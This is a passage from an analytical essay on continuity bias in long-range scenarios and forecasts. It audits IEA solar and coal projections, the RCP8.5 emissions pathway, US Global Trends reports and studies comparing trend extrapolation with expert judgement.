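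Of the study's 993 scenarios, 588 came directly from nine storylines, which were the five Shared Socioeconomic Pathways and four from the IPCC report that had excluded surprises. The few people who decided what those storylines should cover therefore also decided it for most of this research. Scientists who reuse a storyline may not repeat the warning about what it leaves out.

### Four proposed causes

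The examples that Rothman and colleagues give, together with Lauer's data, allow a rough check of the four causes they propose for continuity bias.

One assumption is that change is gradual. In a 1986 essay, Harvey Brooks described a hope that surprises "will average out" over the long run. This is sometimes reasonable. For example, a bad harvest in one country and a good one in another partly offset each other in the world total. But nothing offsets a single break that changes the growth rate from then on.

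They also blame scientific reticence, the reluctance of researchers to publish speculation that they cannot support. They argue that this produces bad science, because continuity is arguably the least plausible future. But a continuous future, like Kahn and Wiener's surprise-free projection, can be unlikely and still be more likely than any particular alternative. Researchers will usually have less evidence for a specific break than for the trend, so reticence is sensible when they are asked for one scenario. It becomes a problem when it leads them to leave discontinuities out of every scenario in a set.

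The third cause is the need for governments to agree on an assessment. Rothman and colleagues contrast the IPCC with the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, a large international study that had more freedom because governments did not control it. Yet they list its scenarios among those that followed smooth paths. The process behind the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways was also less formal than its predecessors, but its simulations were still continuous. Rothman and colleagues attribute this to habits that the main participants brought from the earlier intergovernmental work. That may well be true, but it suggests that removing governments from the process would not do much by itself.

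The last cause is mathematical tractability. Modellers also drafted most of the narratives for the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, so their influence extends beyond the equations. Lauer and colleagues found that researchers had quantified 65 per cent of the scenarios and left the rest as narratives. On the economic scale, where the present scores 11 and its opposite −11, the quantified scenarios averaged 9.7 and the narratives 8.2. On the government scale, where the present scores 5, the averages were 4.4 and 2.4. Both differences are in the direction Rothman and colleagues would expect. But the narratives stayed fairly close to the present too, particularly on the economy, so the mathematics explains only part of the pattern. It may explain even less than the averages suggest, because modellers could have chosen the more conventional stories to quantify.

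These criticisms come from a small, closely connected group. Raskin and Swart both worked on the Global Scenario Group's scenarios, which they now present as the alternative. Raskin also co-wrote *Global Discontinuity*, which calls that set the only one to highlight discontinuous restructuring. Rothman helped write van Notten's typology, and van Asselt worked on the typology, the 22-study comparison and the observations of Dutch futurists. Lauer and colleagues want researchers to develop more post-capitalist scenarios. Agreement among these works is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent researchers would be.

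Still, some of the critics worked on the projects they criticise. Swart co-edited the IPCC report that excluded surprises, and *Global Discontinuity* shares two authors with the paper that set out the narratives for the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways. These critics have little to gain by exaggerating the projects' faults, and they know how the decisions were made.

### When is it reasonable to leave a break out?

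The IPCC's exclusion makes sense because researchers use emissions scenarios as baselines. They run a model with and without a climate policy and compare the results. Including a world war in both runs would make the comparison harder to interpret, and would rarely help anyone choose between a carbon tax and a subsidy.

Some shocks also have little effect on the quantity being projected. Rothman and colleagues define a discontinuity as a lasting shift in structure, and exclude disturbances after which a system returns to its earlier path. Their main example is nevertheless the Covid-19 pandemic. Global carbon dioxide emissions fell sharply in 2020 but were back near their previous level a year later. Omitting the pandemic therefore barely affects a projection of warming in 2100, but it would make a plan for hospital capacity badly wrong. Because the same scenario set can be adequate for one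 user and dangerous for another, counting its discontinuities is not enough to judge whether it suits a particular use.

Tangredi instead defends baselines as a way to coordinate planning. When many organisations with conflicting interests take part in a defence review, they need a common view of the future so that their competing proposals address the same problems. A baseline can provide that view without being likely to come true, as long as the planners also consider the wild cards.

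These defences are much weaker when the trend itself could cause the break than when the cause comes from outside it. Raskin and Swart point out that the models behind emissions scenarios do not include the damage that climate change could do to the economies and populations producing the emissions. A high-emissions scenario can therefore show a century of growth undisturbed by the resulting warming. Excluding "disaster" in that case removes a possible consequence of the scenario's own assumptions. An AI scenario would have the same flaw if its systems became steadily better at AI research but, without explanation, the research never sped up.

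## How did past energy and emissions scenarios turn out?

Counting the discontinuities in published sets shows what their writers imagined, but checking whether they imagined enough requires a retrospective audit, which compares a set with what later happened. Two families of scenarios have had especially close audits. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, has published scenarios in its *World Energy Outlook* for more than thirty years, and climate researchers have supplied the IPCC with emissions scenarios since 1990. Both families contain large errors, in opposite directions. In the IEA's scenarios, solar installations repeatedly stopped growing, but actual installations kept growing. In the highest emissions pathway, coal use grew for the rest of the century, but its actual growth slowed within a few years.

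### Three decades of energy outlooks

In *Paving the way towards a sustainable future or lagging behind?* (2025), Lopez, Pourjamal and Breyer reviewed every edition of the outlook from 1993 to 2022. They compared two kinds of scenario with the historical record: outlooks, which project where existing policies lead, and normative scenarios, which work backwards from a goal such as limiting global warming. Lopez, Breyer and a colleague reported in a pv magazine summary that projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, but projections of renewable electricity were much too low, especially for solar power.

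In *Hits and Misses*, Pielke (2025) examined the same data and found that the outlook scenarios tracked total demand well. Actual demand rose in a nearly straight line, interrupted only by the financial crisis and the Covid-19 pandemic. For most of this period, solar supplied so little of the world's energy that even a very large error in its forecast hardly affected the total. A planner who checked only total demand would have concluded that the scenarios were working.

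The IEA's projections for coal were first too high and later too low. The 2006 to 2008 editions of its *World Energy Outlook* projected a massive increase in coal-fired electricity, and by 2010 the agency had cut that projection substantially. The 2020 to 2022 editions cut it again, and the central scenario in the 2020 edition had coal demand never returning to its pre-pandemic level. But demand recovered, and the *World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) reports that it had grown 50 per cent faster since 2019 than demand for natural gas, the next fastest-growing fossil fuel.

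The errors were more consistent for nuclear power. Pielke notes that actual generation has trailed every normative scenario since 2010. Teske, in *IEA World Energy Outlook*, reviewed the Outlook's editions from 2000 to 2020 and also concluded that they overestimated nuclear power, along with fossil fuels and carbon capture, and underestimated renewables.

Some of these auditors have a stake in the result. Breyer has criticised the IEA's solar figures for at least a decade, and his university's own research envisages 63.4 terawatts (TW) of solar capacity, about four times the 2050 figure in the IEA's most ambitious 2022 scenario. But Pielke, whose main complaint is about scenarios with too much coal, interprets the solar data the same way, and the error is large enough to see without an elaborate method.

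### Solar projections that stayed flat

Auke Hoekstra, a Dutch energy researcher, made the error famous with a graph that he updated for several years. It compares actual annual solar installations with those projected in successive editions of the outlook. According to Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the central scenario keeps annual installations at about their current level for decades. A year later, actual installations have risen, so the next edition's projection starts from a higher point but is flat again.

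If annual installations stay flat, total capacity still grows, but by the same amount every year instead of by the same percentage. The agency therefore corrected the level of its projection every year but not the slope.

Koomey considers this inconsistent with what was known about manufacturing. The cost of solar panels has fallen by 20 to 25 per cent with each doubling of cumulative production. The world had about 500 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity at the end of 2018. Installing 100 GW a year for twenty years would have increased capacity fivefold, or about 2.3 doublings, and reduced the cost by another 40 to 50 per cent. The scenario therefore implied that panels would become far cheaper but annual demand would not grow. It left out the feedback in which more sales lower the price, which increases sales further.

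Koomey also compared the scenarios within each edition. Renewing expiring policies, rather than letting them lapse, almost doubled projected annual installations by 2040 in the 2017 edition and raised them by about half in the 2018 edition. More ambitious policies roughly doubled them again in both editions. Koomey infers that the agency treated policy as the main driver of solar power, and perhaps the only one. But if policy had caused the past growth, keeping the same policies should have produced more growth in the projections, which instead went flat.

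One possible explanation is that the agency's model limited how much solar power an electricity grid could absorb. Koomey does not know whether it did, but he and his colleagues found three layers of arbitrary limits in a US government model in 1999. Those limits held back wind power even when the researchers added a high carbon tax.

The IEA was warned by 2015 that its renewables forecasts were too low. According to pv magazine's *IEA renewables forecast inadequately low, includes serious errors, says NGO* (2015), the Energy Watch Group, a German-led organisation, complained that annual renewable installations stopped growing even in the IEA scenario it considered most optimistic. The group added that solar had already reached the investment costs that the IEA assumed for 2025 to 2040.

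### Would extrapolation have done better?

Voronoi's *Global Solar PV Capacity Was 12× a 2010 IEA Projection for 2025* (2026) compares the IEA's 2010 central scenario with the capacity actually built. Capacity had grown about eightfold in the five years to 2010, from roughly 5 GW to roughly 40 GW. The last column in the table below shows what capacity would have been if that growth had repeated every five years.

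| End of year | IEA's 2010 scenario (GW) | Actual capacity (GW) | Growth of 2005–2010 continued (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 57 | 222 | 320 |
| 2020 | 110 | 710 | 2,560 |
| 2025 | 197 | 2,383 | 20,480 |

In 2015, the extrapolated trend was 1.4 times too high and the scenario was 3.9 times too low. By 2025, the trend was 8.6 times too high and the scenario was 12 times too low. The trend was closer at every date, but over fifteen years both would have been too inaccurate for planning a power grid.

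Extrapolation from a later date was far more accurate, because growth had become steadier by then. Capacity grew about 3.2-fold between 2015 and 2020. An analyst who assumed the same growth over the next five years would have projected about 2,270 GW for 2025, within 5 per cent of the actual figure. Holding annual additions at their 2015–2020 average would have given only about 1,200 GW.

So the agency's mistake was to assume every year that growth would stop immediately, when nothing in the data suggested this. Growth slowed after 2010, from about 50 per cent a year to a little over 25, and a careful forecaster might well have expected some slowing. Solar is the best-known case of extrapolation beating an official projection, so it cannot show how well extrapolation works in general. That requires tests on many technologies that were not selected for their success.

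### The agency's defence

The IEA answers that its outlook contains several scenarios, "none of which is a forecast". Each shows what would follow from certain policies. If governments then adopt stronger policies and solar grows faster than the scenario showed, the scenario was not wrong, because it assumed weaker policies. This fairly describes the scenarios' purpose, and governments did adopt many new policies after 2010.

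However, the defence does not explain the errors in the normative scenarios, which assumed stronger climate policies than governments adopted. Pielke finds that real solar installations far exceeded those scenarios too. In the 2022 edition's most ambitious scenario, which reaches net-zero emissions by 2050, installations peak at 657 GW a year in 2040. The IEA's own count for 2025 was 605 GW worldwide, according to pv magazine USA's *Solar PV led world energy demand growth in 2025* (2026). The industry association SolarPower Europe counted 664 GW, according to PV Tech's *World adds 664GW solar PV capacity*, and Jäger-Waldau's *Snapshot of photovoltaics* (2026) puts the total at almost 700 GW. By these last two counts, the world passed the scenario's peak 15 years early.

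The agency's set had no scenario showing what would happen if solar kept growing quickly. A net-zero scenario describes one route to a target, not the fastest possible growth of each technology, and a route with more nuclear power and carbon capture needs less solar.

The IEA also publishes forecasts, to which the defence does not apply. In October 2025 it forecast that the world would install about 3.6 TW of solar between 2025 and 2030, with a slight slowdown from 2026 to 2028 (pv magazine USA, *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth*, 2025). A year later it forecast 3.6 TW again, this time for 2026 to 2031 (Touriño Jacobo, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*, 2026). Both forecasts average about 600 GW a year, roughly what the world was already installing.

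### Flat again in 2025

The current-policies scenario in the IEA's 2025 outlook, which counts only policies already in force, has solar additions averaging 540 GW a year to 2035, about the same as in 2024. pv magazine reports that the agency attributes this lack of growth mainly to the increasing difficulty of integrating solar power into electricity systems. The outlook's other policy scenario also counts firmly developed policies that are not yet in force. TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035* gives 650 GW a year as the upper end of the range across the two scenarios.

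The 2026 edition came out in November, during a crisis in the Strait of Hormuz that the agency calls the largest energy shock in history. Evans (2026), in the Carbon Brief article *IEA*, reports that the edition's main scenarios nevertheless changed little from the year before, which suggests that the solar projections are still fairly flat. The agency explored the response to the crisis in a separate "case", in which oil and gas could decline more steeply.

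The latest flat projection for solar additions may be about right. *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time* (Power Technology, 2026) reports an analysis by the consultancy GlobalData, which expects additions to fall in 2026 for the first time since 2018 and recover from 2027. It cites policy changes in China, the United States and Pakistan. SolarPower Europe's medium scenario has a fall of 8 per cent. China accounted for about 61 per cent of additions in 2025, so a change in Chinese policy can outweigh growth almost everywhere else. Lopez and colleagues, by contrast, expect additions to reach 1 TW a year between 2025 and 2030, and perhaps 3 TW a year during the 2030s.

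An agency that predicts every year that growth is about to stop will be right in the year it stops, even if its method is wrong. The agency's stated reason for its flat projection, that grids are struggling to absorb more solar power, is better evidence than the projection itself because grid operators can check it.

### The highest emissions pathway

Emissions baselines were wrong in a different way. In 2011 climate researchers published four "representative concentration pathways" as common inputs for climate models. The highest, RCP8.5, is named for the 8.5 watts per square metre of extra energy that greenhouse gases would trap in 2100. It combined a large population, slow improvement in technology, heavy use of coal and no climate policy. Its annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry reached about 105 billion tonnes in 2100, almost three times today's level.

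The pathway seemed less extreme when researchers were developing it. Emissions grew by about 1 per cent a year in the 1990s, but China's industrial boom raised growth to about 3 per cent a year in the 2000s. Raupach and colleagues reported in 2007 that emissions since 2000 had grown faster than in the most fossil-intensive of the IPCC's scenarios. The IEA was projecting its large increase in coal power during the same period. Emissions growth then fell to about 1 per cent a year in the 2010s, so projections that treated the boom as a lasting trend break were far too high.

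In RCP8.5, emissions reach about 46 billion tonnes in 2025. Actual emissions were about 38 billion tonnes, and Evans reports that they may have peaked that year.

Hausfather and Peters started the best-known dispute about RCP8.5 with a comment in *Nature* in January 2020. They argued that researchers, policymakers and journalists often presented it as "business as usual", although its designers had meant it to explore an unlikely, high-risk future. RCP8.5 required coal use to grow about fivefold by 2100, which would exceed some estimates of recoverable coal. They expected the policies of the time to lead to about 3°C of warming by 2100, compared with nearly 5°C in RCP8.5.

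Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy disagreed later that year in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They found that total carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020, including those from land use, were within 1 per cent of the pathway's. They also thought the pathway remained the best match up to the middle of the century. Hausfather and Peters replied that the agreement depended heavily on uncertain land-use emissions, and that fossil emissions were already lower than in the pathway. The low and high pathways had also barely separated by 2020, so a close match on cumulative emissions was weak evidence of which one the world would follow.

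Burgess and colleagues, including Pielke, looked for the cause of the gap in *IPCC baseline scenarios have over-projected CO2 emissions and economic growth* (2021). They used an identity that splits emissions into four factors:

emissions = population × income per person × energy used per unit of income × emissions per unit of energy

Burgess and colleagues compared each factor in the baselines with observations from 2005 to 2017, and found that income per person explained most of the gap, because it had grown more slowly than the baselines assumed. Emissions are the product of these factors, so if income grows one percentage point a year more slowly than projected and the other factors do not change, emissions will be about 11 per cent below the projection after twelve years. They expected coal to widen the gap by 2040, because the baselines included much more coal than the IEA projected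 for that year.

Some climate scientists still find RCP8.5 useful because a strong signal makes it easier to see how a climate model responds, and because thawing permafrost or other feedbacks could add greenhouse gases that the emissions scenarios do not include. Those are good reasons to run an extreme case, but not to describe it as where present trends lead. The team designing scenarios for the next round of climate-model comparisons has since judged emissions that high implausible, citing cheaper renewables, climate policy and recent emissions.

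The pathway was too high partly because the modellers expected too little of the technologies that the IEA also underestimated. Extrapolating the trend would still have worked for solar in 2015, but not for coal in 2008. Solar growth lowered the cost of further growth, whereas the coal boom depended on one country building heavy industry at a pace it could not keep up indefinitely. Fitting a curve to either series would not have revealed this difference.

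### How a set can fail without making a prediction

People use a scenario set to prepare for a range of futures, and an auditor can check whether that range was adequate. A single scenario's failure to happen is not an error if nobody said it would happen. The clearest failure is an outcome outside the whole range, because a plan tested against every scenario was then never tested against what happened. Outcomes can also fall repeatedly above, or repeatedly below, most of a set's scenarios, in which case anyone who plans for the middle will be wrong in the same direction each time.

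Solar additions exceeded even the IEA's normative scenarios, and its scenarios were too low in edition after edition. This bias was visible long before the audits. If each edition's central scenario were as likely to be too high as too low, ten independent editions would all be too low about one time in a thousand. Successive editions are not independent, because they share a model and much of their data, but this only means that the agency repeated the same mistake rather than making ten separate ones.

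Total emissions stayed within the range of past scenarios. Strandsbjerg Tristan Pedersen and colleagues (2021) compared the four families of scenarios that the IPCC has used since 1990 with actual emissions up to 2018, and found that emissions were close to the medium scenarios in each family. The low growth of the 1990s, the Chinese boom and the later slowdown largely averaged out. The scenarios were less accurate for renewable and nuclear energy. Burgess and colleagues' finding that the baselines were too high is compatible with this, because they examined baselines and their causes over a shorter period. Some overestimation is also to be expected, because baselines leave out climate policies and governments have adopted some.

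A wide set of scenarios passes the range test more easily. In the four pathways of 2011, emissions in 2100 run from below zero to 105 billion tonnes, and only something extraordinary would push them outside that range. Such a wide spread suits a climate modeller who needs to test extremes, but it gives an engineer designing a sea wall little guidance unless someone adds probabilities.

The 2025 outlook has the opposite problem. Its two policy scenarios for solar are only about 20 per cent apart, although annual additions had grown about twelvefold in the previous ten years. From the IEA's count of 605 GW, another year of growth at the 2025 rate of 12 per cent would take additions above the higher scenario's average of 650 GW, and two consecutive falls of 8 per cent would take them below the lower scenario's average.

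Frequent updates can limit the damage from a wrong assumption, but only if they revisit that assumption. Pielke notes that the IEA updates its scenarios every year, while the IPCC does so about once a decade. The IEA had dropped its extreme coal projections by 2010, a year before RCP8.5 appeared in the scientific literature, yet researchers kept using RCP8.5 for many years. But the IEA also updated its solar projections every year, and each edition raised the starting point while still projecting a flat line from there.

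## How did past outlooks on world affairs and technology turn out?

Auditors can check energy scenarios by comparing projected gigawatts with installed ones. Outlooks on world affairs are harder to score because they usually make their predictions in words rather than numbers, though they deal with wars, alliances and financial crises, where breaks matter most. Technology forecasts are a little easier, because a panel can at least check whether and when an invention arrived.

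### The Global Trends reports

The US National Intelligence Council, a small centre for long-range analysis within the country's intelligence agencies, published its first *Global Trends* report in 1997 and has issued a new one about every four years since. Each looked roughly 15 to 20 years ahead. Before writing the 2012 edition, the Council commissioned an academic review of the four earlier ones, and the Council's *Track Record of Global Trends Works* summarises the findings. The reviewers thought the reports "correctly foresaw the direction of the vectors: China up, Russia down", but that China's power had consistently grown faster than forecast. They had a strong impression that the Council underestimated rates of change.

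They also wanted more on crises and discontinuities, and recommended a framework for how trends, discontinuities and crises relate to each other. They wrote that the word "trends" in the titles suggested more continuity than change, though the 2008 edition emphasized likely shocks so much that it nearly abandoned this view. The summary gives no count of right and wrong predictions, so these are the impressions of careful readers, and other readers disagree about some of the directions. The Washington Times (2012) counts as a miss the 1997 edition's expectation that the erosion of the Russian government's central authority would be hard to reverse.

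Extrapolation would not have underestimated China's economic growth. Another 15 years at the pace of the 1980s and 1990s would have made the economy about four times as large in 2015 as in 2000, which is what happened. In *Trending Upward* (2012), political forecasting researchers Michael Horowitz and Philip Tetlock write that the Council judged in its 1997 edition that internal problems would keep China from becoming the region's dominant military power by 2010, and made similar statements in the 2000 edition. Both editions were technically correct on this, but the Council fully embraced the idea of a rising China only in the edition it wrote in 2004, when this was "simply predicting the present".

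They criticize the reports in general for treating the conventional wisdom of the day as a blueprint for the next 15 to 20 years. That can mean assuming that conditions will stay the same or keep changing at the same rate. The early reports made the first mistake about China, much as the International Energy Agency did when it projected flat annual solar installations.

### Extrapolation and judgement in the 2000 edition

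The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2015* (2000) based its judgements about population and natural resources mainly on "informed extrapolation", in which it had fairly high confidence. Its judgements about technology, the economy, governance and conflict, which it called more speculative, distilled the views of experts.

As with energy demand, the report's extrapolation of population was accurate for the total but badly wrong for some of its parts. The report expected 7.2 billion people in the world in 2015, and there were about 7.4 billion. But it expected AIDS to reduce South Africa's population from 43.4 million to 38.7 million, and by 2015 about 55 million people lived there. Antiretroviral drugs, which few South Africans could afford in 2000, had become widely available, so past death rates were no longer a good guide to how many infected people would die. The report also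 thought Russia's population might fall from 146 million to as low as 130 million, but it was still about 144 million.

One of the expert judgements was that the world economy would return to the high growth of the 1960s and early 1970s. At market exchange rates, it then grew by about 3 per cent a year up to 2015, compared with more than 5 per cent in the 1960s. The Washington Times describes this prediction as an extrapolation of the late-1990s boom. If that is right, the Council's two categories overlap, because experts extrapolate too. The report also said that a sustained financial crisis could undo the projection, and one began in 2007. Scorers could therefore count the passage as a failed prediction or as a warning that came true, depending on how strict they are.

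### Terrorism before September 2001

The 2000 edition, published nine months before the attacks of 11 September 2001, predicted that terrorists would increasingly aim for mass casualties and that some adversaries would look for ways to threaten the US homeland. It also named groups based in the Middle East and Southwest Asia as the most likely to threaten the United States. The CIA later posted these passages on a page titled *"Global Trends 2015" Terrorism-Related Excerpts*, so the Washington Times is wrong to report that the edition did not mention the possibility of a terrorist attack on American soil. Horowitz and Tetlock make the more defensible criticism that the first two editions underplayed the threat, placed it in a long list of others and never mentioned al-Qaeda.

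The 2000 edition also had a page headed "Significant Discontinuities", which listed eight possible departures from its main trends. One was an international terrorist coalition with anti-Western aims and access to weapons of mass destruction. The Council kept this page separate from its four scenarios, which differed mainly in how globalisation turned out and how well the major regions got along. Planners who used only the scenarios would therefore have missed the page.

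Readers who did notice the page could still misunderstand it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Dangerous World of 2015* (March 2001) went through all eight discontinuities and took the terrorist coalition to mean drug traffickers and left-wing insurgents in Colombia. The writer was a defence correspondent who took the report seriously, so the item was probably too vague to point anyone towards the right danger.

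A list like this is also hard to score. Horowitz and Tetlock note that some items have happened, such as turmoil in Egypt, while others may never happen, such as an alliance of China, India and Russia. If each of the eight had an independent 10 per cent chance of happening by 2015, there would be a 57 per cent chance of at least one apparent success, even if the Council had no particular insight into them.

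The 2021 edition, which looks ahead to 2040, gives more attention to the speed of technological change. In its summary, the ODNI, which oversees the intelligence agencies, describes people inventing, spreading and discarding technologies ever faster, and lists job displacement among the new challenges. Both statements extend familiar trends without describing AI systems speeding up AI research.

### A hundred innovations

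Kahn and Wiener's 1967 list of a hundred technical innovations "very likely" by 2000 is easier to check. Albright asked eight people with experience in a range of scientific fields to rate each forecast independently, from 1 for a remarkable prediction that had come true to 5 for, roughly, "what were they thinking?" About 45 of the hundred had an average rating of 2 or lower, which counted as accurate. About 80 per cent of the computing and communication forecasts met that standard, but no more than half did in any of the other eight fields, which included health, defence, aerospace and materials.

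Albright's explanation supports trend extrapolation, within limits. In 1967 the capabilities of computing and communication technologies were already rising steadily and their costs were falling. Lower costs made further innovation cheaper and let more people contribute, which sustained the trends. Past progress was a worse guide in fields without such a process. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, observes that anyone who had projected the historical pace of change forward from 1966 would have expected far more change than occurred in materials, transport, pharmacology and lifestyles, and too little only in electronics.

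Kay's remark about electronics is compatible with Albright's 80 per cent, because Albright's panel judged whether an innovation had arrived by 2000. Kahn and Wiener would still get credit for an innovation they expected in 1995 if it arrived in 1980. This method can give a high score to forecasters who seriously underestimate how fast a field will move.

The worst-rated forecasts included human hibernation for months or years, mining with nuclear explosives and inexpensive defence against ballistic missiles. These would have been dramatic breaks, and Kahn and Wiener were too confident about them. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates behind the list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, considers whether they meant this as a prediction. They also gave odds for 25 "less likely" innovations that implied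 probabilities of up to about 83 per cent, so they must have considered each item on the main list more likely than that, although fewer than half came true. Muehlhauser adds that nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same hundred items, so it is hard to know whether 45 per cent was a good result.

### Trend methods against expert judgement

Mullins (2018) compared forecasting methods directly in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, using 769 forecasts made at least ten years ahead, drawn from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. The documents covered technology, economics, population, energy and the environment, and included *Global Trends 2015* and Kahn and Wiener's book. Her team could establish the outcomes of 435 forecasts and analysed 423 after removing outliers.

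A forecast counted as successful if the event occurred within 30 per cent of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast could be three years early or late. By this standard, every method did better than uninformed guessing, and forecasts based on quantitative or qualitative trend analysis were more accurate than those based on expert opinion. Economic forecasts were the least accurate. Forecasters were as likely to expect events too early as too late, so the slowness that the *Global Trends* reviewers noticed does not seem to be a general feature of long-range forecasts.

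An earlier study by the same company, which scored 300 technology forecasts for the US Defense Department, also found that forecasts based on quantitative information were more accurate than the rest. In that study, forecasts looking more than ten years ahead did worse than shorter ones, but in the 2018 study, forecasts for more than 20 years ahead did no worse than those for ten. This may be partly because the scoring rule gives a 30-year forecast an 18-year window and a ten-year forecast only six years.

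The advantage of trend methods may also be partly due to the choice of subjects. Forecasters tend to extrapolate quantities that change smoothly, such as population, and to consult experts about everything else, as the Council did in 2000. Tetlock's research on political experts largely avoids this problem because he compared them with simple rules on the same questions. He collected some 28,000 predictions from 284 experts over about 20 years. Dan Gardner and Tetlock report in Cato Unbound's *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011) that the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than simple algorithms that always predicted more of the same.

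This strongly supports extrapolation as a starting point, but one older study found no such advantage for predicting continuity. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions by Americans with what later happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions that the status quo would continue were not significantly more or less accurate than predictions of change, and specific expertise made no difference. However, people seldom predict that an undisputed situation will continue, so Wise's sample may contain mainly cases where change was a real possibility.

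### The limits of scoring

The forecaster with the higher average hit rate can be less useful for anticipating breaks. If five of 100 questions involve a break, a forecaster who always predicts continuity gets 95 right but misses all five breaks. Another who predicts three of the breaks but raises ten false alarms gets 88 right. If missing a break does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, the second forecaster's errors do half as much harm as the first's. The studies by Tetlock and Mullins show which methods are right more often across many questions. A planner worried about one very harmful break also needs to know how many breaks each method catches and how many false alarms it raises.

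Vague wording makes even the hit rate uncertain. Horowitz and Tetlock counted 220 uses of "could" in the 2008 edition of *Global Trends*, a word they note readers may take to mean anything from a negligible chance to 50 per cent or more. The vagueness is partly deliberate. *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2015) explains that the intelligence agencies avoid long-term predictions in these reports because they consider them effectively meaningless. That is reasonable, but it means nobody can fully check how accurate the reports are as forecasts.

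The result also depends on who scores the forecasts. The futurist Hines reports that he and several colleagues rated their own past forecasts as about 67 per cent accurate, while Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for his predictions about computing, claimed that 78 per cent of his were exactly right. Hines found it sobering to compare these figures with the verdict of Albright's outside panel. The forecasts were different, so self-scoring may not explain the whole gap, but anyone scoring their own vague prediction is tempted to choose the most generous interpretation.

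Famous failures can make analysts' record look worse than it is, because people remember Pearl Harbor, the September 2001 attacks and the Arab Spring, but not the many years in which analysts correctly expected nothing of the kind. Horowitz and Tetlock note that the Council does not congratulate itself for predicting another decade of peace between France and Germany. *Limits of Prediction*, an article published by the CIA, accepts that people on average predict little better than chance or simple statistical models, but denies that most intelligence estimates are wrong. Hindsight also makes the relevant warning much easier to find. The sentence about a terrorist coalition stood out from the other seven discontinuities after September 2001, but it had not in March.

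Duck of Minerva's *Can't stop thinking about tomorrow…* (2012), a reply to Horowitz and Tetlock, argues that accuracy may be the wrong measure of a forecast because forecasts can change what happens. If dire AIDS projections for countries such as South Africa helped persuade governments to pay for treatment, they were useful partly because they turned out to be wrong.

Some breaks may have been unforeseeable by any method. In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) observe that governments ask intelligence agencies to predict outcomes that may be inherently unpredictable, then blame them for both misses and false alarms. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave each of 20 possible breaks a 5 per cent chance would expect one to happen, and critics would probably ask why the forecaster had considered that one so unlikely. Only the record across all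 20 could show whether 5 per cent was right, and scenario sets without probabilities leave no such record. Horowitz and Tetlock also doubt that even the best analysts with the best methods can see 15 or 20 years ahead.

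## How steady are technology trends, and how often do they jump?

The best evidence for extrapolation comes from tests in which researchers use one rule to forecast the costs of dozens of technologies, then compare the forecasts with the actual costs. In a separate study, researchers searched the history of technology for jumps in trends and counted them.

### Testing rules on the past

The tests use hindcasting. A researcher picks a past year, fits a rule using only the data up to that year, forecasts later years and compares the forecasts with what happened.

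*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six rules for forecasting costs, using 10 to 39 years of data on each of 62 technologies, including transistors and beer. Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, gave the best forecasts. The general form of Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, was close behind.

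The two rules perform similarly because production also tends to grow exponentially. If cumulative production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20 per cent, the cost falls by about 7 per cent a year, a constant rate, as Moore's law predicts. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found that the rules usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts. A rule that combined the two rules fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison.

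Errors grew steadily with the length of the forecast: the square root of the logarithmic error rose by about 0.025 for each extra year. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 (expected range 3 to 12) and 2 cents in 2030 (0.4 to 11).

### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, turned Moore's law into a model that also predicts how wrong its forecasts will be. If *y* is the logarithm of a technology's cost, then each year

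*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + *μ* + *n*(*t*)

Here *μ* is the average yearly change, or drift, which is negative for an improving technology. The random shock *n* has standard deviation *K*. Shocks accumulate in this model, so if progress is unusually slow one year, nothing makes up for it later.

To forecast *τ* years ahead, the analyst starts from the latest cost and continues the average change over the last *m* years. Future shocks add *K*²*τ* to the variance of the error. The estimated drift will also be slightly wrong, and the forecast repeats that mistake every year, which adds *K*²*τ*²/*m*. The total is

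variance of the error = *K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

With five years of past changes, the variance of the forecast error is 10*K*² for a five-year forecast and 100*K*² for a 20-year forecast, so the typical error roughly triples. With 20 years of past changes, the variance for the 20-year forecast falls to 40*K*².

Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies with 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each based on only the previous five yearly changes. Squared errors were about twice as large as the formula implied. Once the model allowed unusually fast or slow years to follow one another, it matched these errors and roughly predicted how they grew with the forecast period. Errors also shrank as Farmer and Lafond used more history, up to 16 years of changes. This is good evidence that the trends were fairly stable, because old data should have made the forecasts worse if the rates of improvement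 had often changed. Some series contained structural breaks, but these were "not so large and so common" that they made forecasting useless.

Useful forecasts can still be very uncertain. Starting from 2013, the model forecast that solar modules would keep getting about 10 per cent cheaper each year, with a 5 per cent chance that they would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. Its 95 per cent range for the 2030 price runs from about an eighth of the median forecast to about eight times the median.

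The choice of technologies probably makes these results look better than a forecaster could have achieved at the time. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 without statistically significant improvement over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster partway through the record could not have known which ones to drop. New technologies may also lack the history the method needs. In *The structure of technological learning*, Atouife and Jenkins (2026) found that plausible assumptions about how learning spreads between designs and regions led to widely different cost paths for equipment that makes hydrogen by splitting water.

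### Models against experts

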